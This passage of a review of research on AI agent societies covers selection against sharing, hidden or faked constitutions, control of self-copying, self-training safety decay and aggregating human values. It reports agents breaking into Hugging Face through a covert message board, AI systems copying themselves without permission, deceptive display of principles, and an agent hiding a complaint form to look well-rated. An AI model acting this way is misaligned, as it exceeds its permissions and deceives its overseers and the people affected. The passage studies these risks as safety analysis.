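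Chassang proves that with very rare mutations, a population of pragmatic and selfish agents spends at least half its time entirely pragmatic, and the fraction can be much higher. In Chassang's related calculation, pragmatic agents start excluding others at 50%, start sharing at 85% and reach the full share of one half at 95%. With ten agents, these thresholds give a figure of about 99%, compared with 0.2% for norm enforcers that never relax their rules.

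The drawback is that people get nothing while pragmatic agents are below the sharing threshold. An inspector who watched only their behaviour in a selfish population couldn't tell them from the selfish agents. Pragmatic agents must also be able to judge how widespread selfishness is, so false reports of it could stop them from sharing.

### What language models did with the constitutions

Chassang then ran the game with a language model, OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, making all the decisions. Each constitution was tested in ten runs of 100 rounds, with 100 farms per run. All farms in a run started with the same constitution.

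The altruist constitution told agents to return at least 50% of their beer to people and to avoid rotten seeds. The norm enforcer version added a rule against trading with anyone who didn't commit to returning at least 40%. It also told agents to reject partners that didn't have rules for choosing their own partners, "including a rule like this one".

The pragmatic constitution was milder than its mathematical counterpart. Agents gave at least 50% if their partner was committed to sharing and 30% otherwise. They also learned what share of all beer had gone to people in the previous round. If that share was above 40%, they applied all their trading rules. Below 40%, they asked only that a partner give something.

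In each round, 40 farms died and were replaced. Each farm had a constitution, a list of up to ten principles, and a 25% chance that the model would rewrite one of them from scratch using only the events of the latest round. Every farm then revised its whole list. The list was also the agent's only memory, so promises to people had to share space with notes on which seeds grew well.

| Constitution | Share of beer sent to people | Units of beer sent to people | Successful trades |
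|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 13.9% | 2,371 | 99.1% |
| Enforcer | 21.6% | 3,412 | 91.8% |
| Norm enforcer | 26.7% | 3,472 | 76.3% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33.0% | 4,334 | 76.5% |

Norm enforcers gave people a larger share of their beer than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more beer in total, because they refused so many trades that they produced 17% less. Pragmatic agents made about as many successful trades as norm enforcers and gave people about a quarter more beer, though with ten runs each, this difference is only borderline significant.

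Sharing declined over time under every constitution. In the last 20 rounds, people received only about 6% of the beer in the altruist, enforcer and norm-enforcer runs. The constitutions' promises to people grew weaker or more conditional, or gave way to advice about seeds and growth, though few constitutions became openly selfish. Agents also kept refusing trades after most of the sharing that the refusals were meant to support had gone.

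Pragmatic agents also ranked first with two other models. With Qwen3-8B, a small open model, they sent 34.4% of the beer to people, compared with 27.1% for norm enforcers. The ranking of the other agent types was less reliable. In one of two single runs with GPT-5-mini, norm enforcers did worse than simple enforcers.

The pragmatic agents' lead may come partly from repetition. Three of their five principles mention giving beer to people, compared with one of the altruists' two, so a single rewrite was less likely to remove the idea. Their prompts also included a reminder every round of how much people were getting. Giving the same reminders to agents with other constitutions would show how much of the lead came from being pragmatic.

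### How much was selection?

Chassang chose the high rates of death and rewriting to save money, because faster change meant paying for fewer rounds. The high rates also make it hard to tell how much of the decline came from selection.

A 25% chance of rewriting one of ten principles each round gives each principle a 2.5% chance of being rewritten. Even if all farms had grown equally fast, only about 8% of the altruists' original sharing rules would have survived 100 rounds. On the crude assumption that a farm gives half its beer while it has the rule and nothing afterwards, rewriting alone would bring the average share over those rounds down to about 18%, not far above the 13.9% in the experiment. A run that handed out new farms at random would separate the effect of rewriting from that of unequal growth, but Chassang doesn't report one.

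The mathematical model shows that selection can wear down concern for people. The simulation shows that a generous constitution can erode when agents keep revising it for performance, and that refusing to trade slows the erosion. The simulation provides weaker evidence that unequal growth was the main cause.

### Hidden principles and self-sufficient agents

Refusing trade can enforce a norm only if agents can tell whom to refuse. Chassang assumes that they can read one another's constitutions. An agent that displayed a norm enforcer's constitution but acted on a different one would find as many partners as a real enforcer and, with s = 0.5, grow twice as fast. A population that trusted such displays would be no safer than one of simple altruists.

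Chassang acknowledges this problem. Anthropic publishes the constitution for its model Claude, but checking that an agent applies its constitution to every important decision is harder, and a thorough check might expose a company's trade secrets. Agents could instead judge one another by past behaviour, but they would observe it with some error, and Ely and Szentes found that small amounts of cheating are advantageous under those conditions. Their result doesn't apply directly, because their model works through prices, but it is a reason to doubt that a merely good record of behaviour would be enough.

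Mutual enforcement also requires agents to need one another. If one company's agents grew the barley and hops and brewed the beer, a boycott by everyone else wouldn't slow them down. Chassang concludes that mutual enforcement can't work where production is highly concentrated. It could still work if most agents ran on models from a few companies, as long as the agents remained separate and had to trade.

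### Ideas that spread without new agents

The farming game copies whole agents, but a population can also change when ideas spread between existing agents. Chassang thinks this is closer to what happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, since official reports don't suggest that the agents made full copies of themselves.

According to an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which Chassang quotes, one agent left its findings on the hidden message board, along with a mistaken belief about how the task was scored. A later agent accepted both and began to direct hundreds of others. Another agent noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued because its peers were doing it. At least one agent called the attack "clearly unethical" and refused.

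Bacteria do something similar when they pass on small rings of DNA that carry resistance to antibiotics, sometimes even to other species. A useful trick can likewise carry a bad goal with it. Refusing to trade is a poor defence against this, because an agent doesn't need a trading partner to read a message board. An idea that spreads this way doesn't have to help its carriers grow, so we can't tell from the farming game whether such ideas would tend to help or harm people.

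### Controlling copying and revision

Selection stops if agents can't gain extra copies by doing well. In the later paper on digital societies, Yamakawa proposes that the society design and start agents when it has work for them, instead of letting agents copy themselves. It would build new agents from a shared library of designs, so they wouldn't have to resemble any agent already running.

An important feature of the model by Ely and Szentes is that each machine passes on its own software, errors included. If every new agent came instead from the same tested design, a small cheat in one agent would not be passed on to later agents. Companies already copy language models in roughly this way, by running many instances of one stored model.

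An agent can pass on more than its stored model. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, point out that prompts, memories and tools can also persist and change. They propose that developers check whether a system of agents can create new instances, pass on changes, vary, face selection and reach outside resources. For high-impact systems, they also propose that developers record how each version descended from earlier ones and prevent agents from deploying themselves unsupervised. In the farming game, a designer could start by storing the promise to people separately from the notes on seeds and letting agents revise only the notes.

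Yamakawa does not specify who would control the copying. The digital society would manage itself, because Yamakawa thinks it would be too large and complex for people to manage, and its common goal would be its own survival. Yamakawa also warns that advanced agents that start out aiming to help people will probably become more concerned with their own survival over time. Even if agents in such a society never competed for growth, they might do nothing for people.

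#### Breeding and escape

Others want people to keep control of copying. In the *PNAS* paper *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide which AI systems reproduce, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which an open environment does the selecting. As the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains, they warn that imperfect control over reproduction favours whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. They also doubt that breeding would keep AI under control. Farmers could breed animals for traits such as wool without making them harder to control, but developers select AI for intelligence, which may help it deceive them. They conclude that people must have complete central control over AI reproduction.

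The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks this overstates the present danger. *The Selfish Machine*, which he wrote with Friederich, argues that selection directed by intelligent people needn't produce selfish traits, since people can select for obedience. In *What Does AI Want?*, he adds that a deployed language model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its success doesn't affect how many copies of it there will be. He still supports a ban on releasing agents that replicate themselves.

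In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) respond that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behaviour, which may not reveal rare and catastrophic failures. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or exploited security flaws to copy themselves without permission. They accept that this ability didn't come from evolution, but it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

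The two sides agree that agents multiplying freely would be dangerous, and differ mainly on how close that is. For an agent society, a case between breeding and escape may be more pressing. A company that runs more copies of whichever purchasing agent earns the most has a breeder's full control over copying, but it selects for profit. In the model by Ely and Szentes, firms also chose which machines to buy and power, and people still ended up with nothing. So human control over copying helps only if the people who have it select for what other people need and can measure that need well.

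### Societies that train themselves

Even without competition, concern for people might fade because nothing renews it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Devil Behind Moltbook* that an agent society cannot keep improving itself, remain completely isolated from people and stay safe all at once.

In the model, agents repeatedly generate a batch of outputs and retrain on it. The agents are safer the more closely their outputs match an ideal distribution, which gives every possible output the probability it should have by human standards. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the mismatch. It is zero for a perfect match and grows especially large when the agents almost never produce an output that is likely under the ideal distribution.

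Repeated training first threatens safe behaviour that is rarely needed, such as warning a hospital about an unusual drug interaction. If such a warning appears on average once in every 1,000 outputs, a batch of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, which leaves the next round of training with no example of it. Wang and colleagues assume that a behaviour becomes less likely when neither it nor anything similar appears in the batch. Under that assumption, the warning is even more likely to be missing from the next batch, and may eventually disappear.

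This is a plausible way for a society to forget, but it doesn't prove that safety must be lost. The argument depends heavily on the assumption about missing behaviour, and the paper's formal conclusion is only that isolated societies "typically" degrade. The paper also uses the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to show that an isolated system can't gain information about the human standard. The theorem doesn't rule out the system keeping all the information it started with.

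By the same argument, rare harmful behaviour would also go missing from batches. Because the measure compares whole distributions, a society that ended up repeating one harmless sentence would count as having lost much of its safety, even though it had lost only variety and harmed no one.

One remedy that Wang and colleagues suggest also seems to conflict with their claim of impossibility. They propose regularly comparing the agents with the original model and resetting them if they have drifted too far. This requires no new information from people, so an isolated society that kept a copy of the original model could apparently do it.

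#### The evidence from Moltbook and from small tests

Wang and colleagues present Moltbook as a closed society in which safety has decayed. Moltbook fits their model poorly because people can prompt the agents and post through the agents' accounts, and because the examples show agents conversing rather than retraining on one another's output.

Some of the examples can also be read more charitably. Agents invented a religion called Crustafarianism, which Wang and colleagues call a shared hallucination, though it could just as well be role-play. When one agent posted what looked like a secret access key, others warned against using it and advised replacing it, while joking along. Wang and colleagues count this exchange as a "collusion attack". A more worrying post called for the destruction of human civilisation, and replies added detail to the plan. But a few striking posts can't show that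 agents were becoming less safe over time.

Their experiment does measure change over time, following agents based on Qwen3-8B through 20 rounds of self-improvement. In one version, one agent set questions and another learned to answer them, and both were retrained. In the other, agents discussed topics and stored summaries in memory. The researchers then used a known attack to try to get harmful answers. In the retrained version, the average harmfulness of the answers rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale. Harmfulness rose more slowly in the version with memory, but its scores on a test of truthfulness fell faster.

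These results suggest that safety training can wear off when agents learn only from themselves. They come from one small model that gave harmful answers under attack from the start. The experiment had no comparison group that received human feedback, so it can't show that isolation caused the decline. Retraining a model for any new task might have had a similar effect.

Most of the other remedies that Wang and colleagues propose rely on outside input, such as real-world data or human reviewers who check a sample of the agents' output before the next round of training. The reviewers would need to know what to approve, but Wang and colleagues treat the ideal distribution as given and don't explain how people who disagree about what is acceptable would agree on one.

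## Deciding which goals are acceptable to people

Suppose the city's delivery agents start driving past a block of flats at three in the morning. The roads are empty, the food arrives fresh, and no other agent needs the street at that hour. In Yamakawa's terms this is a socially acceptable goal, because it serves the common goal of keeping the city supplied and doesn't conflict with any other agent's local values. The people in the flats can't sleep, but their objection doesn't count under this definition because they aren't agents.

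Yamakawa's test accounts for people's interests only through the common goal. This matters less on a planet whose settlers haven't arrived yet than in a city, where the council would have to foresee every harm to residents when it worded the goal. The council could also add an agent to represent residents, whose local values, such as quiet at night, the other agents must not obstruct. But someone would still have to decide what that agent should defend and when it should give way.

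### A minimum common value

Yamakawa's plan for agents that help keep the peace among humans depends on a minimum common value that all of humanity can accept. As a candidate, Yamakawa suggests the Sustainable Development Goals, 17 aims that United Nations member states adopted in 2015. The goals include ending hunger, promoting economic growth and acting on climate change.

The goals show that governments can agree on a list, but not that they agree on what any item requires. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) gives the example of a factory that pollutes a region. Two people who both appeal to the good of the community reach opposite verdicts, one defending the factory because it brings jobs and the other opposing it because it pollutes.

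*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes a dilemma in defining "human values". If the term means specific things that everyone values, there are effectively none, because people want conflicting things. If it means ideas that everyone accepts, such as justice or welfare, they are too vague to direct an AI system. The philosopher Iason Gabriel made a similar point in 2020 about a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which converged on principles such as fairness and privacy but differed over what these meant and who had to follow them.

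A weaker version of Yamakawa's premise is easier to defend. Korinek and Balwit (2022) point out in *Aligned with Whom?* that a society can agree that option A is better than both B and C without agreeing on how B compares with C. For example, nearly everyone would rather have a late parcel than a blocked ambulance, even if they disagree about lorries at night. So people probably agree enough to rule out some outcomes, but not enough to give agents a single goal to maximise.

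### Serving a user and serving everyone affected

Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues its operator's goals, regardless of how that affects others. They call it socially aligned if it pursues the broader goals of society and takes into account everyone it affects.

Suppose a supermarket's agent arranges night deliveries, which save the supermarket $200 a night. Fifty households lose sleep, and each would pay $10 for a quiet night. The agent does exactly what its owner wants, but it causes $500 of harm to save $200.

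Social alignment is compatible with some harm. If the lorries woke only ten households, the harm would be $100, and a society that simply added up gains and losses would allow the deliveries. Societies also permit some harms outright. A supermarket with a better agent takes customers from its rivals, and most countries accept that as fair competition.

Measuring harm in dollars favours richer people. A rich household might pay $50 for a quiet night and a poor one $2, so an agent that routes lorries to minimise total harm measured this way would tend to send them down the poorer street. Anyone setting limits for agents has to decide whether that is acceptable.

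The remedy also depends on what the operator wants. In one of Korinek and Balwit's examples, a recommendation system keeps people engaged on a social network but increases political polarisation. If this dismays the operator, he gave the system too narrow a goal and will want to correct it. If he knows about it and carries on, the system is serving his goals, and someone else will have to make him change it. Developers have a commercial reason to make systems serve their operators, and Korinek and Balwit warn that social alignment may be an afterthought.

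### Shared prohibitions

The council could give the delivery agent a short list of things it must never do, such as injuring people or blocking an ambulance. Human rights are an obvious source for such a list. Gabriel argues that people can endorse human rights for different reasons, such as a belief that life is sacred or that rights promote welfare. Political philosophers call this kind of agreement an overlapping consensus.

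Such a list leaves most choices open. Rights not to be harmed have wide support but don't help an agent much in choosing goals, and rights to goods such as health care, which would help more, have less support. The night deliveries probably violate nothing on the list. The council could add "no serious disturbance", but residents and shopkeepers would then disagree about what counts as serious. One lorry might also stay within the limit when a hundred together exceed it.

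People who agree on a prohibition may stop agreeing once it costs money. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) point out in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* that even preventing human extinction is disputed, because some people would rather spend the money on other things, such as care for the sick.

### Fair procedures

Gabriel's main proposal is to look for a fair way to choose principles among people who will go on disagreeing, rather than for the true morality. One such method is John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose rules without knowing who they will be. Someone choosing a rule for night deliveries might turn out to be the shopkeeper, the driver or a light sleeper on the ground floor. They might then give an AI agent a rule such as "deliver at night only if the worst-affected households also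 gain", perhaps through cheaper food or soundproof windows.

But the same thought experiment can produce different rules. The economist John Harsanyi used a version of it to argue for giving everyone's welfare equal weight and maximising the total. Harsanyi's rule could allow the deliveries that keep ten households awake, while a rule that put the worst-off first would forbid them unless those households gained something in return.

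A real vote would make the decision more legitimate than an imagined agreement would. But the council would first have to decide whether only the residents may vote or everyone who eats the food may, and putting that question to a vote would again require deciding who votes.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people should negotiate standards for each use of AI. An agent can't hold a negotiation before every delivery, so it could follow standards that people would probably agree to. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) likewise proposes approximating such an agreement in ways that fit the time and computing power available. A fixed set of quiet hours would be a simple approximation.

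Negotiation is weakest where agents do the most harm to outsiders, because the owner of a harmful system may gain more by refusing to agree. Disagreement matters less when an AI system affects only its user, since each person can run their own. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues still expect people to negotiate minimal safety standards, because everyone has reason to avoid the worst outcomes. They also think people will agree on standards more easily than on how much weight each person's preferences deserve.

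### Adding up preferences

The council could instead give the agent a score to maximise, based on everyone's preferences. Harsanyi proved that if everyone's preferences and the agent's all meet certain standards of consistency, and the agent always prefers what everyone prefers, then its score must be a weighted sum:

U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each U on the right measures how good an outcome is for one person, and each w is that person's weight. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. It also assumes that numbers can represent each person's preferences, but people often find it hard to compare options even for themselves.

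Using only rankings avoids those numbers but creates another problem. Suppose the supermarket, the residents and the parents at a nearby school each have one vote on when the lorries come.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Supermarket** | Night | Morning | Afternoon |
| **Residents** | Morning | Afternoon | Night |
| **Parents** | Afternoon | Night | Morning |

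Suppose three people vote on whether an agent should act in the morning, afternoon or night. Two of the three prefer night to morning, a majority prefers morning to afternoon, and a majority prefers afternoon to night. Whichever time the agent picks, a majority would prefer another. Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is general. With three or more options, any rule based only on rankings that meets a few modest conditions will sometimes fail to produce a consistent order, unless one person dictates the result.

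Developers already aggregate preferences when they train a model on the judgments of many human raters. If most raters overlook some form of discrimination, the model will probably overlook it too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the people most at risk of harm, or letting them veto a decision. They would treat preferences as evidence of what people value rather than as the target itself.

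*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) goes further, calling it impossible to align a single system fairly with many stakeholders, and describes an alternative in which stakeholders set their own targets. But when stakeholders share a street, giving each of them an agent only replaces a disagreement inside one agent with a conflict between several agents.

### Norms that depend on role and place

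People follow different standards of behavior with friends and at work, and Leibo and colleagues argue that AI systems should also adapt to their setting. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be wrong for a customer-service agent. Communities maintain these standards by showing approval and disapproval, and the standards can be arbitrary and change over time.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reach a similar view by starting from roles. They want an AI system to meet the standards of its job, as a self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. The delivery agent would have to meet the standards of a considerate courier and follow local customs. It might deliver at three in the morning in the market district, where the bakers are already at work, but never before eight near the flats.

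In a later paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing … quilt* (2025), Leibo and colleagues reject the assumption that people with enough time and information would converge on one ethics. They propose letting communities customise the AI systems they use, within broader social constraints, and spreading authority among users, developers, platforms and regulators. They argue that courts, legislatures and habits of compromise hold societies together even when people's values never converge.

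Local norms are hard to apply when an action affects more than one community. A lorry delivering food at night may cross several districts, and the residents its noise disturbs may not be the ones who receive the food. Courts can eventually settle such disputes, but the agent has to choose a route before they do.

Customs can also be unjust. As Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, some societies once considered slavery appropriate. An agent that learns from approval and disapproval might conclude that residents of a district that never complains don't mind the noise, when they have learned that complaining is useless.

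These four methods fail in different cases, so a council could combine them. Prohibitions could overrule the worst customs, customs could settle everyday matters, and a fair procedure could handle disputes between districts. Surveys of preferences could inform all three. People would still argue about which method should apply. For example, a supermarket might treat its delivery times as a local matter when residents think the deliveries violate their right to sleep.

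### When people's values change

Limits that people accept today may look wrong to them later, and Gabriel warns against tying AI too closely to present-day morality. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) modelled what could happen if everyone had a personal assistant fitted to their past preferences.

In the model, a user's values are a point, V, in a space with many dimensions. Another point, E, marks the values that would serve the user best in current conditions, and it moves as conditions change. The assistant's estimate of the user's values is M. Leaving out random exploration and the influence of other people, the equations are

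rate of change of V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

rate of change of M = λ(V − M)

The user learns from experience at rate w and moves towards the assistant's estimate at rate α, while the assistant updates that estimate at rate λ. Tomašev and colleagues call α "alignment strength", but it measures how much the assistant influences its user.

If conditions change steadily at speed v, the user's values trail behind them by

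(v / w) × (1 + α/λ)

With the paper's default settings of w = 0.05, α = λ = 0.1 and a drift of 0.002 per step, a user without an assistant would lag by 0.04 and a user with one by 0.08. Raising α to 0.5 increases the lag with an assistant to 0.24. An assistant that updates its estimate faster causes less lag.

Users may not notice that they are falling behind. The gap between user and assistant is v/λ, or 0.02 with these settings, no matter how strongly the assistant influences the user. In the model, people trust an assistant that matches their values, so with a gap this small they rely on it 99.8% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

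They also simulated a sudden change in conditions. Users with α = 0.1 recovered quickly, while those with α = 0.5 were still far behind when the run ended 120 steps later. The paper describes the second group as trapped, but it also proves that disturbances in the basic model always die away, so this kind of value lock-in is long but temporary. With the default settings, the equations imply that about 37% of the gap would remain after 120 steps at α = 0.5, compared with about 6% at α = 0.1.

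The delay can spread to institutions that follow public opinion. If institutions respond as fast as people learn, conditions change at half the speed they otherwise would. Adding assistants with the default settings reduces that speed from a half to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call the effect "double stagnation".

#### Shared principles and shared data

Assistants can also make different communities more alike. Suppose two communities' circumstances favour values of +1 and −1, and every assistant also follows a fixed set of developer principles at 0. If the principles influence users as strongly as experience does, the communities settle at +0.5 and −0.5, even if they never meet.

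In another version of the simulation, the assistants learn from one another as well as from their users. When they learn much faster from one another than from their users, their estimates converge but remain different from their users' values. This version most closely resembles an agent society because the assistants have contact with one another and the users don't.

The model's main result follows almost directly from its assumptions. The assistant always pulls users towards their past, and E is defined as where they should go, so more influence can only do harm. Modelling an assistant that helped its user learn something new would require a different equation. Tomašev and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello and colleagues in which short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, for at least two months. That is good evidence that AI can change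 people's minds, but not for the model's assumption that an assistant pulls them towards their past.

### Who gets to move the standard

Tomašev and colleagues propose that an assistant should reduce its influence when its user falls behind, and update its estimate of the user faster. In their simulation, users adapted well when the assistant did both. When it only reduced its influence, its outdated estimate later pulled users back.

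To do this, the assistant needs data on how far the user's values are from the best ones for current conditions. Nobody can measure that distance directly, so developers would have to choose substitute signals, and their choice would determine which changes count as progress. The model also assumes that people should adapt to every change in conditions. As Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge, keeping earlier values could protect people if their society began to abandon human rights.

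An agent that adapts to people may also find it easier to change them than to change its own behaviour. If a delivery agent scores well when residents don't complain, it could drive more quietly, make the complaint form harder to find, or wait for residents to get used to the noise. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that people's preferences adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and that nobody has a clear test for telling legitimate changes in values from illegitimate ones.

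The risk grows when people learn about the world through their agents. In one version of Tomašev and colleagues' model, the assistant filters what its user sees. If it filters half, the default lag rises from 0.08 to 0.18, and the lag grows without limit as the filtered share approaches 100%. In Yamakawa's plan, the agent society would observe people's values and settle their conflicts, but it would also persuade and educate people, so it could satisfy them by changing what they value.

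In response to this worry, Leibo and colleagues argue that people should build decentralised feedback systems that grow stronger when someone tries to manipulate them. This describes what such a system should do but not how to build one. Decentralised feedback should help against a single manipulative agent, but it would help less if most agents ran on the same model and influenced people in the same direction.

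It also matters why a standard changes. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, distinguish revising a position for good reasons from giving in to pressure. In their small test, two older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, tended to go along with users and were poor at revising positions for good reasons when values were in dispute. The same distinction could apply to an agent's limits. Residents who have lived with the lorries give a reason to change the rule if they vote to allow them, but not if they merely stop complaining.

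People should be able to change limits to correct old mistakes, but making changes too easy leaves the limits open to manipulation. How fast a limit should change therefore depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Quiet hours on one street can change monthly with the residents' wishes, because the council can easily reverse a bad decision. Prohibitions on serious harm should change slowly. People should run the procedure for changing them, and some of the information they use should come from sources other than the agents. Agents could still report that a prohibition no longer fits, as long as people make the decision.

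## Setting rules in advance and settling conflicts between agents

When two delivery agents want the same loading bay, a rule such as "first come, first served" could prevent a dispute. Without a rule, they could ask a third agent to decide. Either way, agents can keep forming their own goals and have to give way only when those goals conflict.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (1995), in *On social laws for artificial agent societies*, consider a building at Stanford University with about 100 mobile robots, programmed by different members of the department. One programmer couldn't plan for all of them, and would have to start again whenever someone added a robot. If the robots instead planned freely and took every clash to a central arbiter, their requests could overwhelm it. But if every robot kept to the right of the corridor, head-on collisions would stop without any discussion. Shoham and Tennenholtz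 call such a rule a social law.

### Two robots on a grid

Suppose robots move around a small warehouse with four rows and four columns. At each step, a robot can move to a neighbouring square or stay put. Two robots on the same square have collided, and they can't sense one another. One law that works makes every robot keep moving round a single loop, following these numbers from 1 to 16 and then back to 1:

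| 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 3 |
| 13 | 12 | 11 | 2 |
| 14 | 15 | 16 | 1 |

Robot A is on square 13 and its goal is square 11, while robot B is on 11 and its goal is 13. If both took the direct route, they would crash on square 12. Under the law, both move one square per step in the same direction around the loop, so they stay the same distance apart and can't collide. B arrives in two steps, and A goes the long way round in 14.

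Under this law, a robot on a grid of 100 by 100 squares might need 9,999 steps to reach the square next to it. Shoham and Tennenholtz's better law, which requires robots that can sense their immediate neighbours, lays a network of one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. If there are few robots for the size of the grid, a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid n squares wide takes at most about t + 2n. A 100-step trip on the 100 by 100 grid would therefore take at most about 300 steps. If stopping and starting again takes a robot little time, say 1.5 steps, a simpler version of the law cuts this to about 150. Quick acceleration might therefore help these robots more than an elaborate communication system.

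The robots still decide where to go and in what order. The law restricts only how they get there, so it can stay the same when their local goals change.

### Finding a useful law

A social law specifies which actions are forbidden in which circumstances. Shoham and Tennenholtz judge a law by the situations that agents may need to move between, which they call focal states. In the warehouse, these could be the squares where robots collect and drop off goods. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that will reach any other focal state, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A ban on all movement would prevent collisions but wouldn't be useful, because no robot could get anywhere. Each new restriction makes the other agents more predictable but also removes some of an agent's own options.

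Keeping right is an easy law to think of, but useful laws are hard to find in general. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding one, or establishing that none exists, is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method always finds one in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of states an agent can be in.

Their proof turns a well-known logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a search for a law. The puzzle is to set switches on or off to meet every demand on a list, where any one of three settings is enough to meet each demand. Each demand becomes a gap the agent must cross, and each setting becomes an action that crosses the gap only if the law forbids the opposite action. A law that gets the agent across every gap also solves the puzzle, so a polynomial-time method for finding laws would also solve 3-SAT in polynomial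 time.

A computer can find a useful law, if one exists, in polynomial time when four conditions hold. An agent has only about log n ways of leaving any given state, the number of focal states is fixed, and the law must allow plans that always pass through the same states and take no more than about log n / log log n steps. If designers drop any of the last three conditions, the problem is NP-complete again.

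Shoham and Tennenholtz also prove that designers can find a law in polynomial time when an agent's state splits into only about log n separate parts, each with a limited number of settings and affected by only a few laws. This case is probably more relevant to real machines, because a robot's state usually splits this way, into parts such as its position, its direction and the angle of its arm. Designers have to find a law only once, before the agents start, though they may have to search again if the agents or their tasks change.

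Several laws may be useful for the same system. *Minimal Social Laws* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 1998) recommends choosing the one that restricts agents least, because it gives them the most room to adapt when their abilities or objectives change.

All these guarantees assume that every agent obeys, but robot A could reach square 11 in 4 steps rather than 14 by breaking the law. It would move up from square 13 to 8, which is forbidden, and then follow the loop. It wouldn't hit robot B, but it would hit any robot moving from 7 to 8 at the same time. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when each agent has a different designer, some laws may be irrational to follow. Keeping right is an equilibrium, because once everyone else does it, a robot on the left is likely to crash, so agents have their own reason to obey. If a law requires some agents to take a longer route, it needs either agents that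 will obey it anyway or a penalty for breaking it.

### Choosing rules for the values they serve

A traffic law lets agents reach their goals, but the results may still be ones that people dislike. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose rules by their effect on stated values. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, do this by simulating a society under many different sets of rules. They turn each value into a formula, f, that scores any state of the society from −1 to 1. The alignment of a set of rules N with a value v is then

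alignment(N, v) = the average of f_v(final state) over many simulated runs

Their example is a society of 200 agents that pay taxes into a common fund, which grows by 5% and is then paid back to the agents. Ten agents always try to avoid paying. The rules set the tax rate for each of five wealth groups, how much each group gets back, the chance of catching an evader, and the fine. The score for equality is 1 − 2G, where G is the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality from 0 to 1. The score for fairness is 2p − 1, where p is the share of evaders who end up in the poorest fifth. A search program then improves the rules by repeatedly combining sets that score well.

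The rules that the program chose for equality alone scored −0.28 on fairness, meaning that on average only 36% of evaders ended up in the poorest fifth. The rules it chose for fairness alone scored 0.60 on equality, but they also impoverished many agents who had paid their taxes. Montes and Sierra then searched for rules that served both values, multiplying the two scores together, and found rules that scored 0.71 on equality and 0.88 on fairness. The search for equality alone had missed this good compromise, and the rules it found had made the two values look incompatible.

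Choosing how to combine the scores is a value judgement. With an average, a large gain in fairness could offset a collapse in equality. Montes and Sierra also describe a search that maximises whichever score is lowest, so that no value can be sacrificed to raise another. *Multi-Value Alignment in Normative Multi-Agent System* (2023) instead treats each value as a separate target, even when different groups of agents hold values that can't all be satisfied. Such methods generally produce a range of compromises, and a person still has to pick one.

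Montes and Sierra also use the Shapley value to measure how much each rule contributes. This is the average difference a rule makes when it is added to every possible combination of the others. Under the equality rules, tax rates had a Shapley value of 0.50 and no other rule exceeded 0.07. A designer could use these results to drop rules that restrict agents without doing much good.

#### What the scores measure

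Agents that could all say they value equality may still rank rules differently, because the ranking depends heavily on the formula used to define equality. Sierra, Osman and colleagues (2021), in *Value alignment*, compared three tax rules in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Both get 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 9 and the other gets nothing. When one player's behaviour was fixed and the other's was random, a player who wanted equal totals always preferred a tax that rises with winnings to the other two. If the player wanted equality only when it required no sacrifice, the taxes usually tied.

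A bad outcome can also satisfy a single value. *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems* (Montes and Sierra, 2020) defines an alignment equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no agent can better satisfy its own value by changing only its own strategy. If both players in the same game value only equality, they are in equilibrium when both always cooperate and get 6 each, but also when both always defect and get 3 each, because their payoffs are equal in both cases.

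In *Encoding Ethics to Compute Value-Aligned Norms*, Serramia, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) start from judgments about actions, so they don't need to simulate a society. For each value, someone scores how good or bad it is to perform an action and how good or bad it is not to. The designer also supplies candidate rules that oblige, permit or prohibit these actions. The method discards any set whose rules contradict or duplicate one another, then uses standard optimisation software to find the best remaining set.

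In one of their examples, agents come across litter. One candidate rule permits them to kick it out of the way, a second obliges them to clean up litter in their path, and a third obliges them to clean up all the litter they see. The method can choose only one of these, because the first contradicts the other two and the third already covers the second. Judging actions one by one is simple, but it can miss the effects of many agents following the same rule. If 50 agents see one piece of litter and all of them have to clean it up, they could block the street.

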